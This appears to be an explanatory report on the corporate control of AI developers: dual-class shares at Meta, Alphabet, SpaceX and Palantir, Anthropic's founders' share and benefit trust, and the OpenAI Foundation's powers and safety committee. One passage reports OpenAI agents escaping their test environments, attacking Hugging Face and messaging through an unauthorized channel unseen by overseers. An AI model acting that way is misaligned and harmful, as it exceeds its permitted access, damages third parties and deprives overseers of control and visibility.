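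Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together control 52% of the votes while owning less than 11% of the company, according to *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, a shareholder proposal on the website of PRI, an investors' network. Neither founder has a majority alone, so if they disagreed, the other shareholders could decide the matter, which cannot happen at Meta.

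### SpaceX and xAI

SpaceX bought xAI, which develops the Grok models, in February 2026 and went public in June. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes Class A shares with one vote each and Class B shares with ten. In May, Elon Musk, the founder and chief executive, held 12.3% of Class A and 93.6% of Class B, which gave him 85.1% of the votes, according to investingLive (2026). A later version of the prospectus, the *S-1/A*, put his share of the votes at about 82.4% after the offering.

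The offering can explain only a small part of this decrease. SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026) gives its size as 556 million new Class A shares, plus up to 83 million more if there was enough demand. At the expected price of $135 and the target valuation of $1.75 trillion, SpaceX had around 13 billion shares and some 60 billion votes, so the new shares carried only about 1% of the votes. Presumably the two filings also counted the existing shares differently.

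Musk's economic stake is less certain. The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) puts it at about 42%, based on an early version of the filing, but the percentages from May imply that he held nearly half of all Class A and Class B shares. His control gap is therefore between 30 and 40 points. This is smaller than Zuckerberg's because Musk owns much more of his company.

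SpaceX has a further rule that makes Musk's control harder to dilute than Zuckerberg's. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2026), an association of pension funds and other large investors, points out that Class B holders, voting separately, elect 51% of the directors for as long as any Class B share exists. On a board of nine, that is five seats. Musk holds most of the Class B shares, so he could still choose a majority of the board even if SpaceX issued so many Class A shares that he lost his majority of the general votes.

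Class B therefore works much like a fixed-percentage share for the most important decision shareholders make. It also protects Musk's job. Before the offering, pension funds complained in a letter that he "can only be fired if he votes against himself", in Fortune's (2026) summary, because only a vote of Class B can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director.

The charter also authorizes 10 billion non-voting Class C shares, which SpaceX had not issued when it went public. SpaceX could therefore raise money as Meta plans to, without first creating a new class of shares.

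| Company | Votes per share | Founders' economic rights | Founders' votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | Class A 1, Class B 10, Class C none (from January 2027) | About 13.4% | 60.6% |
| Alphabet | Class A 1, Class B 10, Class C none | Less than 11% | 52% |
| SpaceX | Class A 1, Class B 10 | About 42%, possibly more | 82.4% |
| Palantir | Class A 1, Class B 10, Class F variable | Must be at least about 4% | 49.999999% |

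### When special votes end

A sunset clause ends special voting rights after a set time or event. Meta's, Alphabet's and SpaceX's super-voting shares have no expiry date. A share loses its extra votes when its holder sells it to an outsider, but a founder who never sells can keep those votes indefinitely. SpaceX can also issue new Class B shares to Musk's relatives and certain entities connected with them, so the special votes could outlast him.

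The simplest clause ends unequal votes on a set date. The Council of Institutional Investors recommends ending them within seven years. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a shareholder proposal, asks Meta to phase them out over the same period, but Zuckerberg can defeat it with his own votes. Under a rule of seven years from listing, Google's founders would have lost their extra votes in 2011 and Zuckerberg his in 2019, before either company's current spending on AI. Musk would keep his until 2033.

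Even if the charter sets a date for founders' extra votes to end, a founder who controls the votes and the board could amend the charter to postpone that date, unless the other shareholders have a right under the charter to vote separately on the change.

Other clauses, such as Palantir's 100-million-share threshold, depend on how much the founder still owns. Palantir's threshold is quite lenient. In August 2020 the founders had about 502 million shares and rights to shares, so they could sell four fifths of those and still control 49.999999% of the votes. If they fell below the threshold, Class F would have only ten votes per share, or about 0.3% of all votes at the April 2026 share count.

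A clause can also end a founder's extra votes when the founder dies or leaves. Under Palantir's charter, by contrast, the founders keep their votes even if the company dismisses them, and when one dies or withdraws from the voting agreement, the others control the whole block. The ownership threshold then falls by about 57 million shares for Karp, 31 million for Thiel and 12 million for Cohen. If Karp and Thiel both withdrew, Cohen could control nearly half of the votes with about 12 million shares, or 0.5% of the company.

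Meta's new agreement requires Zuckerberg to stay for eight years, according to Dina (2026), in *Zuckerberg would be ‘paying to serve’ under wealth tax, Meta says*. A duty to stay is not a sunset clause on its own, and it doesn't help shareholders who want him to leave. Anthropic's founders' share does have a clause tied to departure, under which the share ceases to exist if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven co-founders remain in the company that holds it.

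## Anthropic: a founders' share and a trust's share in one company

Two individual shares determine who controls Anthropic. The founders' share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters and belongs to a company that the seven co-founders own. The other share belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose financially disinterested trustees use it to elect a majority of Anthropic's board. Neither share pays its holder anything. The structure took effect when Anthropic completed its stock market listing on November 20 (Anthropic, 2026).

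Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the founders' 50.1% and the trust's majority apply to different decisions, so it makes no sense to add them together. The 50.1% counts when shareholders vote, and the trust has no vote there. The trust's majority is four of the seven board seats, and the founders have no vote on who fills those four.

### The five classes

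Anthropic describes five classes of common stock in its registration statement:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Full |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Same as Class A |
| F | Founder LLC, the co-founders' company (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
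| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |

Like Palantir's variable share, Anthropic's Class F share gains votes whenever the company issues voting stock, so new investors dilute the other Class A holders but not the founders' share. Anthropic's share is stronger because it carries 50.1% of the vote by itself, and the founders can also vote their own Class A shares. Palantir's share only raises its founders' total vote to just under half.

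Class N lets a partner invest billions without affecting any vote. Anthropic sold 313 million Class N shares privately at the same time as the public offering, according to overfeed.news' *Anthropic announces closing of initial public offering* (2026). It also put 846.8 million, about 5% of the company, into its own Public Benefit Fund. A Class N share generally turns into a Class A share when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, who then gets a vote. (Amazon and Google also have influence through their contracts with Anthropic, which is a separate matter.)

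Class E is the most obscure of the five. Before the listing, The Information reported that employees' shares would break ties on some corporate issues, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026). Popular AI says they vote on "specified protections". They matter most to the question of who can change the trust.

### The founders' company and the trustees

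Founder LLC has seven members: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president and board chair; and Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Any four of them can direct the Class F vote (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*), so the Amodeis need two of the others, whereas Zuckerberg can decide alone at Meta. Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021, is not a member, although Anthropic says in the prospectus that people often call him a co-founder.

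The trust has five seats. In October 2026 it had four trustees, whom Lichtenberg lists:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, is chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative and earlier helped to run GiveWell, which evaluates charities.
- Richard Fontaine heads a think tank on national security, the Center for a New American Security.
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026.
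- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security, joined in October.

Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. They have no authority over Anthropic's strategy or daily management, so they do not approve models or set safety rules. They can advise the company and replace directors whose decisions they dislike. This is the same kind of indirect power that a majority shareholder has in an ordinary company, but the trustees have it over only four board seats.

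### Electing the seven directors

The listing changed who elects one of the seven directors. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) worked out the earlier arrangement from the company's charter. A Reuters report on a draft of the filing, in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), describes the new one.

| Seats | Who elected them before the listing | Who elects them now | Directors in early October 2026 |
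| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four | The trust | The trust | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, one vacancy |
| Two | Common shareholders | Class F and Class A together | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei |
| One | Holders of voting preferred stock | Class F and Class A together | Yasmin Razavi |

The founders' 50.1% of the vote lets them fill every seat that Class F and Class A elect jointly. The founders therefore elect three directors, the trust elects four, and the public elects none. The seat that preferred investors used to fill now belongs in effect to the founders, and in September Anthropic had not yet named who would take it after the listing.

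These investors had already lost some influence. Under earlier versions of the charter, certain decisions needed the approval of either 61% of the directors or the investors' director. On a full board, 61% means five directors, so the trust's four could not have made those decisions alone. loops found no such rule in the September 2026 version, though an unpublished agreement with investors may have given their director other powers.

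The trust's majority is also recent. Anthropic announced the trust in 2023 and promised that the trust would elect most of the board by September 2027. On April 14, 2026, the trust appointed Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Anthropic declared the promise fulfilled. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, judged that the trust had "kinda" elected a majority by then. But in May Jay Kreps resigned from one of the trust's board seats, and by October 7 the trustees had not replaced him.

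For those months, the trust had chosen only three of the six sitting directors, though it had the right to choose a majority. The charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie, provided he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. Dario Amodei, his sister and the investors' director could therefore have outvoted the trust's three.

If all four of the trust's seats were filled, its directors could dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive, or order the company to hold back a model, even if all seven founders objected. Amodei would remain a director, because the trust cannot remove the directors whom Class F and Class A elect.

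The founders also have some influence over who is considered for the board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, another Reuters report, explains that Anthropic used its exemption as a controlled company to put Daniela Amodei on the board's nominating and corporate governance committee, where Nasdaq ordinarily requires independent directors. The trustees can still choose their four directors without the committee's permission.

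### A shareholder proposal and a merger

Suppose a pension fund proposes that Anthropic publish a report every time it shortens the safety testing of a model. If every Class A share votes in favor and the founders vote Class F against, the proposal fails by 50.1% to 49.9%. Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares about this in its filing. The trust can't help the pension fund, because Class T has no vote on such proposals. But if the trust's four directors support the idea, the board can order the report without asking shareholders.

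A merger involves both powers. Under Delaware law, the board must first approve the merger agreement, and then holders of a majority of the voting stock must approve it. Say a technology company offers twice the market price for Anthropic:

1. The offer goes to the board. If the trust's four directors vote against it, it fails there, and the shareholders never vote.
2. If the board approves, the shareholders vote. Class F presumably has its usual 50.1% here, so the founders can defeat the merger even if every other shareholder wants the money.
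3. If the trust's directors and the founders both agree, they can sell the company over the objections of all the public shareholders.

A buyer who acquired every Class A share on the market without the board's approval would own most of the company, but would have only 49.9% of the votes and could not elect any directors.

Before the listing, Anthropic's charter also required the company to notify the trust in advance of certain transactions, such as the transfer of a majority of its shares or of a sufficiently capable model. loops presumes this was meant to give the trust time to act through its directors.

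### Changing or ending the trust

The trust's seats on the board would give it little power if shareholders could abolish it at will. The post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes Anthropic's early description of the trust, which mentioned "failsafe" provisions. These let large enough supermajorities of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent.

The old charter allowed two ways to do this. Until November 2025, one required 75% of the voting power, excluding non-voting preferred stock and the trust's own shares, according to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2026). The other involved majorities of the founders' stock and the preferred stock.

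By September 2026 the charter looked safer for the trust. loops found nothing in it that let shareholders override the trustees. Anthropic could convert the trust's stock into ordinary shares only with the consent of the trust and supermajorities of several other classes. loops still assumed that some large majority of shareholders could dissolve the trust under the trust agreement, which was not public. A paper that Fortune (2026) summarized in June similarly held that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust.

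The position since the listing seems different again. Mowshowitz concluded from a close reading of the registration statement that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. This would explain why Anthropic created Class E, and it fits the report that employees' shares would act as tie-breakers. But the exact majorities are unconfirmed, and so is whether Class A holders must also agree. Stokel-Walker (2026) says in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that changing the structure needs substantial agreement from several parties, which is compatible with Mowshowitz's reading but no more precise.

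Under Delaware's default rules, founders and employees could not do this. Normally, only the board can propose a charter amendment, and the trust elects most of the board. An amendment that harmed Class T in particular would also need a separate vote of Class T, whose only share belongs to the trust. So if Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic must have written a special procedure into its charter or the trust agreement. This could be a power to amend the trust agreement, which would leave the Class T share's rights intact but could change who votes it.

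Such a route would make the trust's independence depend partly on the staff. At OpenAI, an employee revolt and pressure from investors brought Sam Altman back as chief executive four days after the board dismissed him in November 2023. Anthropic's employees work for the founders and would probably support them in a similar dispute, though they might not if the founders wanted to abandon safety commitments that had attracted employees to the company. The employees' vote gives the trust some protection because the founders cannot overrule it without the employees' support. That protection is weakest when the founders are popular, which could well include times when they and their staff are making the same mistake.

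Anthropic has also planned for Class T disappearing or passing to somebody who doesn't share its mission. Directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. This is a much weaker safeguard than the trust, because the duty to balance profit against that purpose is easy to meet.

### How much the founders own

The co-founders each hold about 240 million Class A shares, which add up to 1.68 billion of Anthropic's roughly 18 billion shares. They owned roughly 10% of the company before the offering and own about 9.3% now.

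The co-founders have all pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. The table shows their votes if they do so and the total number of shares stays the same. The last column uses 98% instead, because Lichtenberg reports that a co-founder could give away that much and still keep a say over Class F.

| | Now | After giving away 80% | After giving away 98% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shares per founder | 240 million | 48 million | 4.8 million |
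| All seven founders' economic rights | 9.3% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| Votes from Class F | 50.1% | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| Votes including their Class A shares | About 55% | About 51% | About 50% |
| Control gap, in percentage points | About 46 | About 49 | About 50 |

The total votes row accounts only for the Class N shares in the Public Benefit Fund and the private placement. Amazon, Google and other partners hold additional Class N shares, so there are fewer Class A shares than the row reflects, and the founders' share of the votes is slightly higher. It could be higher still after the donations if founders give shares to foundations they direct.

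Honoring the pledge would widen the founders' control gap to slightly more than Zuckerberg's 47 points. They would still care about Anthropic's share price, because 48 million shares are worth about $4 billion at the IPO price of $83 (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). But they would personally lose less than they would today from delaying a profitable model, and also less from making a foolish decision.

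A founder who sells too many shares has to leave Founder LLC. If a founder can part with at most 98% of their shares, each must keep about 4.8 million, and three founders could keep Class F in existence with 14.4 million between them, or 0.08% of Anthropic. Palantir's founders and their affiliates need to own about 4% of Palantir to keep their special votes.

### When the founders disagree or leave

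Founder LLC's seven members cannot tie on a yes-or-no question if all of them vote. They may still fail to reach a majority if someone abstains, if a departure leaves six members, or if they split among several candidates for a board seat. The Class F votes then follow those of the Class A shareholders.

Suppose six members split three to three on a proposal, and 70% of the Class A votes are in favor. The Class F votes then also divide 70 to 30, and the proposal passes with 70% of the total. If four of the six had opposed it, it would have failed with about 35%.

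If the founders deadlock, the public shareholders therefore decide the vote, even though Class F otherwise protects the founders from them. The founders can also vote their own Class A shares, but these make up only about a tenth of that class. This gives the founders a strong reason to settle their disagreements before a vote. At Palantir, the trustee votes against the proposal if the founders deadlock, which favors the status quo.

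Founders leave the LLC if they quit Anthropic, die, sell too many shares or are removed for "cause". As members leave, the majority needed to direct Class F shrinks, so three people could direct it if five members remained, and two could if three remained. If both Amodeis were among the last three, they could cast 50.1% of Anthropic's votes without anyone else's agreement.

Class F ends if the number of founders in the LLC stays below three for 90 days. In the September report in Ya Libnan, "co-founders or their successors" counted toward the three, while Lichtenberg's account of the October filing mentions only the founders. The difference matters because founders who could name successors might keep Class F going long after they had all left.

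Once Class F is gone, Class A shareholders elect three directors. The trust still elects the other four because Class T does not expire. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on, although the founders may continue to dominate the company until that point.

The board also becomes staggered at that stage, with directors divided into three groups of similar size and serving three-year terms. Seven directors would split into groups of two, two and three. Companies once commonly used this design to defend against hostile takeovers, and Anthropic has long worried about AI falling into the wrong hands. Most large American companies have since moved to annual elections, which make directors more responsive to shareholders.

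While the trust exists, the staggered board adds little protection against a takeover. A buyer of 60% of the Class A shares might need three years to win the three seats open to them, and could never win a fourth. The stagger becomes much more useful if the trust disappears. The same buyer could then take the whole board, but would normally have to wait through two annual elections for a majority, which would give the existing directors, and perhaps the government, some time to respond.

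### Anthropic's reasons and the objections

Anthropic's leaders had no extra votes until the listing. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company wanted the new supervoting shares to help insulate its leaders from outside shareholders. In September, Anthropic asked its existing shareholders to approve the arrangement. It also amended its charter that month, merging the trust's 1,000 Class T shares into one, among other changes.

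Anthropic mainly argues that its seven co-founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It tells investors that this stewardship may lead to decisions that conflict with investors' financial interests, even in the long term. As examples of its restraint, the company cites the limited release of Mythos Preview, a model with powerful cybersecurity abilities, and its choice to use computing power for research and safety instead of building image and video generators.

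Both examples come from before the founders held Class F shares. They are evidence that the founders will give up some revenue for other goals, but they don't show that the founders needed 50.1% of the votes to do it. Anthropic could reasonably answer that public shareholders will be less patient than its earlier private investors.

Even so, the trust already does much to limit the influence of impatient shareholders. It elects a majority of the board, and that majority can refuse any merger and ignore any demand for faster releases. Class F also secures the founders' three seats and lets them decide every general shareholder vote. If Mowshowitz is right, it gives them most of what they need to overrule the trust as well. Class F therefore protects the founders from the trust at least as much as it protects the mission from investors. Someone who trusts the founders more than the trustees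 may welcome that, since trustees can make mistakes too.

Critics have also questioned the trust's independence because the founders helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas School of Law, told Stokel-Walker that this could either help preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He called the whole arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". In the trust's favor, the trustees now elect their successors, and Bernanke and Stubbs, who both joined in 2026, had built prominent careers independently of Anthropic. But electing successors also gives the first trustees a lasting influence on the trust.

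The secrecy is harder to defend. Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, and more than three years later the trust agreement was still not public. On October 22, 2026, four days before Anthropic filed its registration statement, Bilanz ran a Wall Street Journal article, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), which described a trust that could fill most of the board and block important decisions under undisclosed rules. loops also found that the charter refers to an unpublished voting agreement. The trust seems to be a party to this agreement, which might restrict its choice of directors.

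The registration statement addressed part of this criticism by setting out what each class of share can do. It came late for the private investors and employees who had relied on the trust for years, and for outsiders who had wanted to judge whether Anthropic's promises about the trust were credible.

Mowshowitz complains that the trustees' expertise makes the trust look like a body for good governance in general rather than for AI safety. Anthropic says the trustees are meant to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four trustees cover the last three fields well, but none is known mainly for work on AI safety.

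The directors aren't AI safety specialists either, although they can take technical advice and the trustees arguably only have to choose them well. In October the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell, a former White House official. Running a drug company is relevant experience, since it involves deciding whether a profitable product is safe enough to sell. Still, both the committee and the trustees probably depend on Anthropic's own staff, whom the founders lead, to explain what a new model can do.

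Frazier also noted that he had seen no explicit rule requiring executives to defer to the board on whether to release a powerful but possibly dangerous model. Under Delaware law, directors can overrule the chief executive on this as on anything else, and the four directors the trust elects are a majority of a full board. But without a rule that sends such decisions to the board, executives can release a model unless the directors intervene. The trust's directors would have to learn of the danger, understand it and agree to act before the release. If their fourth seat were empty, they might also need the vote of a director the founders had elected.

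## OpenAI: from a capped-profit partnership to a foundation with special rights

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. That nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the business and appoints all of the company's directors, whereas Anthropic's trust elects four of that company's seven. The nonprofit's board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 but had to take him back within days.

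### A partnership with a nonprofit in charge

By 2019 OpenAI expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff, so it created a limited partnership, OpenAI LP. The partnership employed around 100 people, most of OpenAI's staff. The nonprofit was the general partner, and investors and employees were the limited partners. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company because each limited partner could earn only a set multiple of their investment, and anything above that cap belonged to the nonprofit.

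The cap for the first investors was 100 times their money. TechCrunch calculated at the time that a $10 million investment could earn up to $1 billion. Later investors negotiated their own caps, and Altman said in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now", according to a forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. The table compares the original cap with a hypothetical single-digit cap of five times the investment.

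| What a $10 million stake earns | Investor keeps, 100-times cap | Nonprofit gets | Investor keeps, 5-times cap | Nonprofit gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $30 million | $30 million | Nothing | $30 million | Nothing |
| $500 million | $500 million | Nothing | $50 million | $450 million |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing | $50 million | $950 million |
| $3 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion | $50 million | $2.95 billion |

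The first cap was so high that it would reduce investors' returns only if OpenAI became an extraordinary success. OpenAI said that if it did succeed, it expected to create far more value than it would owe its investors and staff.

The nonprofit controlled OpenAI because it was the general partner, and the cap limited only what investors could earn. DeepSeek's partnerships have the same legal form, but Liang Wenfeng controls their general partner, so he decides how his investors' shares are voted and would not use them to remove himself. OpenAI's general partner was a nonprofit with no owners, and in 2019 only three of its eight directors worked for OpenAI. The other five could dismiss the chief executive if they all agreed.

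OpenAI also tried to keep directors' financial interests from influencing their decisions. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake in the partnership at any one time. Those who did could not vote on decisions, such as payouts, where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees signed agreements that put OpenAI's Charter, its statement of principles, ahead of their returns.

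### The dismissal of November 2023

On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The directors needed nobody's permission, since the investors had no votes and Altman had no voting shares. Four days later he returned, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

The directors' worries went back some time. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who was on the board, testified in 2026 that he had been thinking about concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer who briefly replaced Altman, testified that he told different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Other witnesses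 said he resisted the board's oversight. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reported Altman's answer that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board".

All this came out in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, another co-founder, brought against Altman and OpenAI. Musk's lawyers wanted Altman to look dishonest, but Sutskever and Murati had been among OpenAI's leaders.

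Employees revolted against the board, and investors pressed for Altman's return. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, testified that he couldn't get clear answers from the directors about their reasons and feared that staff would leave en masse. Courthouse News reports that he tried to hire Altman and Greg Brockman, the co-founder who had left with Altman, partly to stop them from starting a rival or going to Google. This made the employees' threat to leave more credible, because Altman's supporters could expect to follow him to a well-funded company.

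Only the directors had the legal power to reinstate Altman, and they presumably did so because the company risked losing much of its staff. If its researchers resigned, an AI developer would keep its models and computing contracts, but it would struggle to build the next model. The right to dismiss a chief executive therefore gives directors much less power when the staff can work elsewhere and would rather follow the chief executive than the board.

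An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had prompted the dismissal, though Stokel-Walker notes that people still dispute what happened. If the review was right, November 2023 is only indirect evidence of what would happen if a board stopped a dangerous release. Employees might well support directors who could show them an alarming test result, whereas these directors explained very little. But every later director knows that the last confrontation ended with Altman's reinstatement. Tasha McCauley, who had been "cautiously optimistic" about the nonprofit structure when she joined the board in 2018, resigned after he returned, according to Piedmont Exedra.

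### The plan to end the nonprofit's control

Altman's dismissal and return also set off OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure*. In September 2024, OpenAI was trying to raise $6.5 billion. Altman and the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said at a meeting that investors were concerned about Altman's lack of equity, Fortune (2024) reported. Investors may have thought that a chief executive with shares would care more about their returns. The board had discussed giving him a stake but had not yet decided.

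That December, OpenAI proposed to turn the business into a public benefit corporation that would run itself. The nonprofit would have become a minority shareholder and a charity for health care, education and science, and would have lost the power to choose the company's directors.

The attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it operates, could object because they supervise charities. In Delaware the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people in all areas, benefits all of humanity. Kathy Jennings, the Delaware attorney general, therefore saw her office as representing "all of humanity" in this case.

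OpenAI also had its own reason to keep some control with the nonprofit. *OpenAI considers new powers for its nonprofit board* (Nolan, 2025) reported that in February 2025 the company was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit's board, which would help it fend off a hostile takeover by Musk. Later that year, after prompting from both attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. It completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025.

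In his lawsuit, Musk asked the court to unwind OpenAI's for-profit structure and to direct $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust, according to Fortune (2026). In May 2026 a jury took about two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case. The jury therefore never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had breached a charitable trust, as Michigan Public (2026) pointed out.

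### What the foundation received

The business is now a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the division of its shares at the closing in October 2025:

| Holder | Economic rights | Power over the board |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26%, worth about $130 billion | Appoints every director and can remove any of them |
| Microsoft | About 27% | Can vote with others to remove a director |
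| Employees and other investors | 47% | Can vote with others to remove a director |

The foundation's Class N common stock gives it the right to appoint the directors. (Anthropic also has Class N stock, but it carries almost no votes.) If appointing directors counts as voting, the foundation has 100% of the votes and 26% of the economic rights, a control gap of 74 percentage points, far wider than Zuckerberg's at Meta.

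Only the foundation can appoint directors, but it shares the power to remove them. Not For Private Gain, a group of lawyers and advocates who had opposed the original plan, found in OpenAI's corporate filings that two thirds of the shareholders can also dismiss a director, though they can remove at most a third of the board in any twelve months. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the group worries that investors could use this power against directors they think take the mission too seriously.

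A removal would be hard at present. If the foundation votes its 26% against it, the other shareholders need 66.7 of the remaining 74 percentage points, or about 90% of their votes, which they cannot reach without Microsoft. The foundation would also choose the replacement.

New share issues dilute the foundation's economic stake but do not affect its right to appoint the board. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman* put OpenAI's value at $852 billion in May 2026, and Not For Private Gain (2026) valued the foundation's stake at close to $200 billion in September. If both figures are about right, the foundation now owns a little over 23% of OpenAI.

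The foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which requires growth of about 17% a year. The number of shares is undisclosed, so outsiders can't value the warrant.

Whether the new terms are better for the nonprofit than the old ones depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Before the change, the nonprofit had about 2% of the equity, according to reporting from 2023, plus all profit above the investors' caps. Its 26% stake is clearly better if OpenAI is only moderately successful. But if OpenAI becomes so valuable that most of the caps would have applied, the nonprofit would have received most of the additional profit under the old terms, which were designed for this case. It now shares that profit with the other shareholders. OpenAI has not published the caps, so outsiders cannot calculate how valuable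 the company would have to become for the old terms to be better.

The new stake also affects the foundation's incentives. Unlike Anthropic's trustees, the foundation gains from a profitable release, and it will get extra shares only if the price rises enough within the 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias decisions toward speed. The directors don't receive the money personally, so their incentive is weaker than an ordinary shareholder's, but they might still want much more money for their charity.

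### The attorneys general's conditions

Both attorneys general agreed not to object in return for a long list of commitments. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets them out in full, and Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists largely the same ones. These matter most for control:

- On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission. They may not weigh shareholders' financial interests at all. An ordinary public benefit corporation must balance the two, so this is a much stricter duty.
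- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation and has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety. It can require changes and halt a release, even when the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not be a director of the company. He can attend all its board meetings and receives the same information as the directors.
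- The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell itself or create new shares that vote on directors, with an exception for certain shares issued in acquisitions.
- California's attorney general must get 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to a change of control or to weaker Class N rights.

Suppose a new model passes OpenAI's internal tests and Altman wants to release it on Monday, but the committee thinks the tests were too easy and demands another month of testing. The company's directors can argue that the extra tests would reveal nothing, but not that the delay would cost $2 billion, because the charter forbids them to consider lost sales. If the company released the model anyway, it would break its contract with the foundation, which could replace the directors.

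The attorneys general can go to court if OpenAI breaks its commitments. They can also act if the foundation's directors neglect their duty to the mission, for example by leaving a reckless company board in place. Members of the foundation's board must be available to meet California's attorney general twice a year, and the company's senior staff must be available every quarter.

The commitments have some gaps. Nobody has publicly defined "safety and security issues", and the September 2024 document setting out the committee's powers is unpublished. Not For Private Gain criticizes the mission-only rule for not explicitly covering other decisions where profit and mission may conflict, such as lobbying.

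Neither the foundation's mission nor the company's explicitly mentions safety, so "it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it", the management scholar Alnoor Ebrahim told Fortune (2026). The attorneys general partly addressed this by requiring the company to publish the OpenAI Charter, which includes long-term safety, as the principles it will follow. But the Charter is not part of the company's certificate of incorporation, which makes it harder to enforce.

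### How the safety committee has used its power

Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models. He said its requests for more information had delayed releases on many other occasions, and that nobody had resisted. His testimony is the best public evidence that the committee's power is real, but he chairs the committee, and OpenAI has not said which models or risks were involved. The testimony also suggests that a board can regularly use a narrow power even where its broadest one failed, because staff can accept a delay of a few weeks much more easily than the loss of their chief executive.

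The committee can only stop what it knows about. Stokel-Walker explains that under OpenAI's safety rules, an internal group assesses each model, and then Altman or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release. The committee's members are part-time directors. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the foundation had its own staff to help them oversee the company, although it had hired people to make grants.

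An incident that summer showed why staff might matter. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that some of its AI agents had broken out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part, and OpenAI needed a week to realize that its own models were responsible. Agents had been exchanging messages through an unauthorized channel since May.

The committee could not have prevented this by halting a release, because the damage came from testing before release. Its authority also covers how OpenAI develops models, so it could have demanded stricter isolation of the tests if it had known about the earlier signs. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about them. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the investigation.

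Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, did not help the foundation's case when he testified in the Musk trial that it was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about safety research, which the foundation doesn't do, but the description is still odd because a foundation committee can stop the company's releases.

### The same people on two boards

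At the closing, the foundation had eight directors, and all except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* called the two boards virtually identical and said the foundation's directors largely defer to Altman, who is one of them.

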